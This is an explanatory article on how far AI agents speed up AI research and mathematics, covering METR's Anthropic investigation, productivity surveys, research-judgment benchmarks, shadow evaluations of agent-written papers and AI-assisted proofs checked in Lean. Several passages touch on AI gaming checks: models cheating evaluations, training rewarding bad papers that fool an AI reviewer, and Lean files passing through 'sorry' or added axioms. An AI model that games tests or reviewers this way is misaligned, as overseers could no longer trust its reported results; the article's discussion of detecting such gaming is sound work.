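Part of the gap comes from whose hours each side counts. METR's contractors were much slower than people who already knew the code, by up to ten times according to Naam. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times.

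The two sides also define success differently. METR scores its tasks automatically, whereas an agent at OpenAI can interpret a vague request reasonably and still fail because the researcher wanted something else. The classifier may also count work as a success when it only looks finished, and TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can need substantial correction. Google may use another definition of success, so the nine and 16 minutes don't show which company has the better agents.

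Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to plan a company's work around the hours METR reports. It is less useful for predicting how long real work will lag behind the benchmarks. As he points out, even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress, and a threefold gap is about six. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach eight hours around July 2027, a year after Schrittwieser's date.

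### METR's investigation of Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates cannot show whether AI speeds up research as a whole, because a company may complete many small tasks faster and still wait just as long for its next important result. METR looked for a change in how quickly Anthropic's models improve, in an investigation published on 5 November 2026. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae.

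METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in about two years, with a range of 18 months to nearly three years.

That result relies heavily on Anthropic's three internal models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. In his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results for the public models alone. He thinks it can't explain the results once the internal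 models are included.

METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025, its baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than that baseline, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much models have improved at other work.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, though it regards the 80% as very uncertain. If it is right, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. AI therefore makes Anthropic's current progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

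The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. By Naam's account of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and AI's contribution remains unclear. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its competitors.

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments, and Anthropic had more money. Benjamin Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three to four times a year at OpenAI. The explanations also overlap, because the cost of running agents for research is both a form of spending and a measure of how much AI helps.

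One way to tell whether money or AI's help is the main cause of progress would be to see what happens when spending growth slows. Progress should slow soon afterwards if the main cause is money, but better models should keep the pace high for longer if it is AI's help. METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or methods would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that finding.

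The redactions keep outsiders from settling the matter. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, though METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on what was removed. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His second reason is plausible, but it also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence for acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

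### Helping an expert and replacing one

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

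METR's distrust of such surveys dates from a trial it ran in early 2025, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

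A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 with it, but the programmers felt it had taken about 80. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared the AI to a button that might solve everything at once, which people keep pressing even if it works only 1% of the time.

The slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, which are far more capable. METR had newer data on developers by February 2026, but trials of this kind get harder to run as agents improve, because participants have to do some of their work without AI. The people who gain most from agents are the most likely to refuse, and without them a trial would underestimate how useful AI is. The finding about self-assessment remains more relevant than the slowdown. But an error as large as the one in 2025 would reduce Anthropic's twelvefold gain only to about eightfold, so the more serious problem is that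 individual gains don't add up to a company's progress.

An agent can save an expert time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Under the formula Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval, trying the agent first saves time on average if running it and reviewing its work take less than \(wH\), where \(w\) is the success rate and \(H\) is the time the expert would need alone. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, the limit for a three-hour task is about 83 minutes. Researchers can do other things while agents run, so reviewing the work usually takes more of their time than running the agents. This helps explain why the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

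OpenAI's use of agents has grown much more than the pace at which its models improve appears to have. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Researchers were also writing code faster, and in August they ran more experiments per person than in any month since the count began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had grown too. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar. The two indices use different tests, and most of the extra agent time is too recent to have affected many finished models.

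We should expect this if agents speed up only part of the work. Suppose they make 40% of a research project 12 times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. The project then takes about 63% of its original time, so it is about 1.6 times as fast overall. That happens to be close to METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic, so a twelvefold gain on some tasks can be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

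Neither company reports that agents have replaced its researchers. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of the work on those tasks from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Infobae notes that none of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously. Anthropic also told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

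OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research employees, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Separately, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The answers show how much researchers value agents, but the choices were hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even tools they had just used. A convincing test would give some teams more people and others more agents for three months, then have independent experts judge the results without knowing which teams had the extra agents.

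## Tests of research judgment and whole research projects

OpenAI's researchers usually tell an agent what to build or find out, so its success on their tasks is weak evidence that it could run a project of its own. Suppose the firm's accountant suspects that a pattern in one ledger is a general sign of fraud. She first has to choose a question worth months of work, then design a study that could prove her wrong, which includes deciding which firms' books to compare. She then collects the ledgers and runs the analysis. When she interprets the result, she has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as accounting software that rounds differently. Finally, she has to persuade other accountants, who will look for explanations she missed.

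An agent needs some skill at every stage of research, because even a perfect analysis can't correct for studying the wrong firms. Existing tests mostly measure how well agents carry out a study, because a program can check whether code runs and what score it reaches. Tests of the other stages are small and depend largely on experts' opinions.

### Carrying out a study

In an early test of this stage, *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 published AI papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write rubrics that divide each replication into small requirements, and a language model judges whether each requirement is met. The score is a weighted total, so an agent can earn partial credit for sound code even if it never reproduces the paper's main result. In the first tests, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21%.

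Replication tests whether an agent can follow someone else's plan, since the paper already supplies the question, design and interpretation. The full PaperBench test is also slow and expensive, so there is a lighter version, Code-Dev, that assesses the code without running it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses part of Code-Dev and stops agents after an hour, because PaperBench's standard agents had improved little after that.

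PaperBench is now mainly of historical interest. No full score for the leading models of late 2026 is widely known, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does not include PaperBench among the six research-engineering benchmarks it selects for comparison. The 21% score is therefore no guide to what agents can replicate today.

Newer tests leave more of the method to the agent. In *Import AI 481*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks. An agent gets a description, a few sample cases and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. It decides what kind of model to build, and that model is scored on hidden cases. With $10, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the average score by 45 points, compared with 56 for the human baseline. With $200, the gains were 59 points for the agent and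 66 for the baseline.

METR also examined the quality of agents' ideas on a task with an automatic score. It had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the goal of a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human effort would speed up training by about 4%.

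The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. The human contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A model that could predict which ideas would fail would therefore save them more work than one that only wrote the code faster.

### Choosing a question and designing a study

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a strong research proposal from a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals, using only ratings given with strong confidence. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

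Guessing would give 50%, so the model's score was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human level. With only 92 pairs, the score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers, and it could be barely better than guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred projects would have worked. A model that rated an idea highly when most experts disliked it would lose marks even if it was right. AlphaGo would likewise have lost marks for move 37 if commentators had scored the move as soon as it was played.

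METR's November 2026 update included two tasks that depend heavily on judgment. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation is hard because a bad one can look fine until someone uses it. The designer has to anticipate how a model might cheat, make the tasks hard enough for future models, and judge whether people would learn anything from the score. METR's staff face these problems when they build their own task suites, so they are well placed to spot a weak design.

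Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard that an evaluation can meet without being useful. On that reading, the designs have improved but are not yet useful to METR's staff.

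In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can settle whether such an argument is good, so the result depends on whose judgment METR used as the standard. Press accounts of the two tasks don't define the bar, give sample sizes, or report how far the models trailed people on the arguments. They are enough to conclude that models still lag on both tasks, but not to estimate how soon they might catch up.

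### Noticing that a simulator is wrong

Scientists have to decide whether to trust the instruments behind their results. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built SciResearch-Eval to test whether AI agents can do this, as Clark describes in the next issue of his newsletter. An agent has to work out how well an unknown material conducts and stores heat. It receives data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and fits the data with a simulator of heat flow. In some versions, the simulator is too coarse or leaves out something real, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides, and the agent isn't told. In others, the simulator is adequate but the data are uninformative.

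The agent reports each property as a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100. The developers know the exact values and use a scoring rule that rewards honest uncertainty. A standard rule of this kind gives an interval from \(l\) to \(u\) the penalty

\[
(u-l)+40d
\]

where \(d\) is the distance by which the interval misses the true value, or zero if the interval contains it. Suppose the true conductivity is 10. An agent that reports 8 to 12 gets a penalty of 4. An agent that trusts a faulty simulator and reports 8.9 to 9.1 gets a penalty of 36.2, because its narrow interval misses by 0.9.

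When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models failed. The successful models tried to measure where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on that.

Clark sees the result as a sign that AI-driven science is beginning. Every laboratory needs the skill of working carefully with an instrument that may be unreliable. But the agents had a fixed question and could check the simulator against their own experiments, whereas a scientist may have no second source of data to reveal the fault.

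### Getting a paper past reviewers

Some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to scientific conferences, where reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote them. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its Zochi system got into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

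Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak measure of research ability. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Reviewers also don't have to verify every line of a paper, so they may accept one whose main finding is wrong.

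AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so developers can take advantage of this noise by submitting many. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three will get at least one accepted about half the time, and one who submits ten will do so 89% of the time. Sakana's result is easier to interpret than most because we know it submitted three papers. It shows that the system could sometimes write a paper good enough for a workshop, which is usually less selective than a main conference.

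### Two complete research projects

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, gave each question to an agent without showing it the paper, and had the people who knew each question best grade the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables meets data unlike its training data.

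The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
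| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. During the runs, people stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

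The agents' judgment was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors', but the agents rejected them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. They started with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so they ended up with the weakest. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

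The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

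Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when later experiments contradicted them. The agents also produced minor findings that interested the reviewers. One was that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. If half of an agent's papers deserved acceptance, it would still get two rejections in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. No human team attempted the questions in the same six days, so the deadline may explain some of the shortfall.

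The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the number. More time alone would probably not have helped agents that abandoned their best ideas within hours and left money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same faults appeared. The two cases show that an agent can do the engineering for a research project and still lack the judgment to produce a publishable paper, but they can't show how often stronger models released since then would succeed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) also concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

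### Why automatic rewards favour verifiable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In a simple version, a model tries the same programming task 16 times, and a program gives each attempt \(i\) a reward \(r_i\) of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

\[
A_i=r_i-\bar r
\]

where \(\bar r\) is the average reward. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

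A program can score millions of such attempts cheaply, but research projects are far harder to score. Suppose a company trained a model on 1,000 projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues, with 16 attempts at each. Their agents used roughly $1,100 of model time per project, so the 16,000 attempts would cost about $18 million, which a large AI company could afford. But if an expert needed two days to review each paper, the reviews would take one person about 130 years of work.

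An AI reviewer would be much faster, but training can reward bad papers that it passes by mistake. Suppose one paper in 100 is good, and the reviewer passes 90% of good papers and 5% of bad ones. Only about 15% of the papers that pass are then good, so training mostly encourages bad papers that look good. By contrast, if one program in 100 is correct, and a set of software tests passes 90% of correct programs and only 0.1% of faulty ones, about 90% of the programs that pass are correct.

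The early results of this kind of training were strongest where answers are easy to check (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). For example, the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during the first ten months of 2025. Such scores can rise rapidly without the model getting any better at choosing what to study.

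### Does skill on verifiable tasks carry over to judgment?

One view is that verifiable tasks teach models general habits, such as checking an assumption before relying on it, that carry over to work no program can score. The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task and the newest models' success with faulty simulators both fit this view. SciResearch-Eval shows that developers can make some kinds of judgment verifiable by hiding an answer they already know. Training on many such tasks might teach caution directly.

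Developers could also use AI reviews like those in Kirgis and colleagues' projects as a training reward, if models recognise bad research more reliably than they avoid producing it. But both of the agents' papers in those projects were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have judged them correctly. Developers would first need to know that the reviewer also recognises good papers.

Sceptics expect much less to carry over, because verifiable tasks give little practice in choosing a question or abandoning a weak approach. The two rejected papers are the clearest evidence for this view, since the agents were skilled at engineering but still drew conclusions from tiny experiments. Fable 5's result on research proposals also supports it, as do the accounts of OpenAI researchers who credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pre-training.

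Skill carries over unevenly even between tasks whose results are easy to check. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Success in research may likewise depend on abilities that training on code and mathematics barely develops.

The evidence suggests that progress in engineering partly carries over to research judgment, which is improving but remains well behind. The optimists' best evidence is about how models are changing, while most of the sceptics' evidence is about how good they are now, so the two are compatible. The improvement doesn't prove carry-over, because companies may also have trained their models on experts' ratings of open-ended work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult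 to establish.

The most direct test would be to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models and many more unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents still abandon their best ideas after a few hours, better engineering alone will probably not produce an AI that can run a whole research project. AI would then make discoveries mainly in fields where people choose the question and a program can check the answer, as with the open mathematical problems that models have already solved.

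## Mathematical problems solved with AI

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can discover something nobody knew, because a program can check the proof of a new result just as it can for a known one. Most mathematical benchmarks don't test discovery, since the question writers already know the answers. Each problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath has a definite answer, such as a large number, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches it. The model doesn't have to prove anything, so a correct guess from numerical patterns gets full marks.

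An open problem has no known answer to check a model's work against. The writer of a benchmark question has already found at least one way to reach the answer, so the question is known to be solvable. With an open problem, the claim may be false, or the methods needed to prove it may not exist yet.

On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025, or two or three of the original 50 problems. Epoch then found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set, or all but about one problem. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if errors had made half of the original problems impossible to get right, the best model of 2025 would have scored only about 10% on the rest.

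Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems from the hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, within the fixed budget. With so few successes, the model's true success rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. A model can therefore score near-perfectly on questions with known answers and still fail almost every open problem.

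### How a program checks a proof

Referees can take months to read a long proof, and they sometimes miss mistakes. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automates the check. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies the definitions and many standard theorems. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

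noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things to check after Lean's kernel accepts a proof. The file may add its own axioms, which are assumed rather than proved. It may also contain shortcuts, such as "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without a proof. Software can find both quickly. The third check is whether the Lean statement means what its title claims, which a person has to judge.

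Suppose a Lean file states Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" as any odd number. Lean would accept an easy proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. The proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture, but only someone who read the definition would notice.

According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with a grant for several years. He planned to take for granted the mathematics known up to about the 1980s. Shortly before the lecture, news came that Claude had completed the whole project in eleven days, writing about 14 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was not a new discovery, but it showed that a model could write formal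 proofs far larger than any person could read.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Claude-generated solution to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI's next claim, in September, concerned one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

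The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

\[
\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0
\]

Here \(u\) is the fluid's velocity at each point, \(p\) is its pressure, \(\nu\) is its viscosity and \(f\) is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid doesn't compress. The prize problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down, for instance because the velocity grows without limit in a finite time.

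OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the problem with a nonzero outside force \(f\). The Slovak news agency report *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, from TASR, describes the result as showing that breakdown is possible under certain conditions. The official problem allows a smooth outside force in an example of breakdown, so a forced example can answer the prize question. It would still leave open whether breakdown can occur without an outside force.

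Alpöge had been working on similar questions with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the two released papers in which a smooth outside force makes some fluid equations break down. On 20 November, they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Press reports disagree on whether the problem is solved. Understanding AI treats OpenAI's September result as a solution, but the Hindustan Times' November article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still counts the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem. OpenAI's result is a claimed solution of the forced problem, and the Clay Institute has not yet recognised it.

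### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". Manuscripts and results may not correspond one to one. For example, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cites two OpenAI manuscripts on the same question, one of which reaches a weaker conclusion using a different method.

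Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even where a Lean proof exists, readers can easily mistake which theorem it covers. One family of results concerns the Calderón problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object determine its conductivity inside. According to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), OpenAI's published Lean proof shows that the measurements do not always determine the conductivity when it may vary very irregularly from point to point. The proof does not cover a separate theorem that the measurements do determine smooth conductivities that depend on direction.

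Other mathematicians soon checked and extended some of the results. Joris Roos formalised an estimate in harmonic analysis from OpenAI's argument, and Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to all fields. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) uses several inequalities unmodified from OpenAI's Lean files and adds a formal proof of about 7,400 lines. Such follow-up work is some evidence that a result is useful, which a Lean certificate cannot provide. But these examples cover only a few of the 722 manuscripts, and probably the ones that mathematicians found most interesting.

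### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The best-known result in the October release was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers \(s\) with real part above 1 is the sum

\[
\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots
\]

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have real part 1/2.

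The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to \(x\) differs from a smooth formula that estimates it. Each zero adds a wave to the difference, and the wave's height grows like \(x^a\), where \(a\) is the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the formula's error is about as small as it could be. There are about 279 trillion primes below \(10^{16}\), and the hypothesis implies that the error there is less than about 150 million.

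OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. In its proof, the number was 7/8. This is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, since it would allow an error of around 100 trillion in the same count of primes, leaving out constants and logarithms. It was still a major advance, because nobody had established any such limit before. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), another mathematician calls the implications "staggering". The magazine notes that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

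### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

Anthropic asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year and reported in August that Claude couldn't resolve it but had found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

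According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began the work that led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. The timeline in his own note starts with one of OpenAI's announcements that day. He tried several approaches with an internal version of Claude, turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October, and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. By the next day, 41 days after he started, he and Claude had a proof of a more general statement. On 20 November, he posted a four-page note on his website with a link to about 17 million lines of Lean code.

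The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree \(d\) has at most \(d\) zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero of multiplicity \(m\) at each of \(N\) solutions, then \(mN\le d\), so there are at most \(d/m\) solutions, a much tighter limit than the \(d\) that single zeros would give.

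Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no derivative. In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had combined two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and that he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. The substitute for repeated zeros was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed that, for primes up to \(X\), the chain should have about \(\sqrt X\) links.

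A simplified inequality shows why that length is a good choice. Suppose a chain of \(m\) links limits the error \(E\) in the count of primes by

\[
mE\le X+m^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\le \frac{X}{m}+m
\]

The right-hand side is smallest when \(m=\sqrt X\), which gives \(E\le 2\sqrt X\), an error of the size the hypothesis predicts. A chain of ten links would give a much weaker bound, about \(X/10\). The real argument is far more complicated, but it has the same trade-off between a gain that grows in proportion to the chain's length and a loss that grows with the square of the length.

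Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that there were tens of steps like its choice of length. In a footnote, he says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". His note is the main evidence of who did what. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he published in the week of the company's stock market debut, though he says a cynical reading of the timing is wrong. His account would be easier to assess if Anthropic released a full record of the work.

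### How others checked the proof

The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops Lean, certified the result on 21 November. In a joint statement quoted by Mint (2026), they said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

The first step was to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Mathlib already contained the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It is also short enough for a number theorist to read in minutes, although the proof runs to millions of lines. Two independent tools confirmed that the library's five main theorems matched their intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the technology site iXBT.

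The next step was to check the reasoning. Dozens of people built the library on their own computers and got the same proof file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 source files without errors and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms and did not assume the hypothesis. Two separately written checkers then accepted the whole proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three. A third accepted every file after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps that five files had hit.

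The checkers worked on an exported copy containing only the logical steps, in case the original files held malicious code. Two of the programs the communities used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. An error in the result would have to get past all these programs, which is very unlikely.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day. Sernau's team replaced some of the original arguments in rewriting the proof, so the team's success is further evidence for the result.

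### What the result covers

The library also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study how primes divide among different remainders. The simplest nontrivial example is

\[
L(s)=1-\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{5^s}-\frac{1}{7^s}+\cdots
\]

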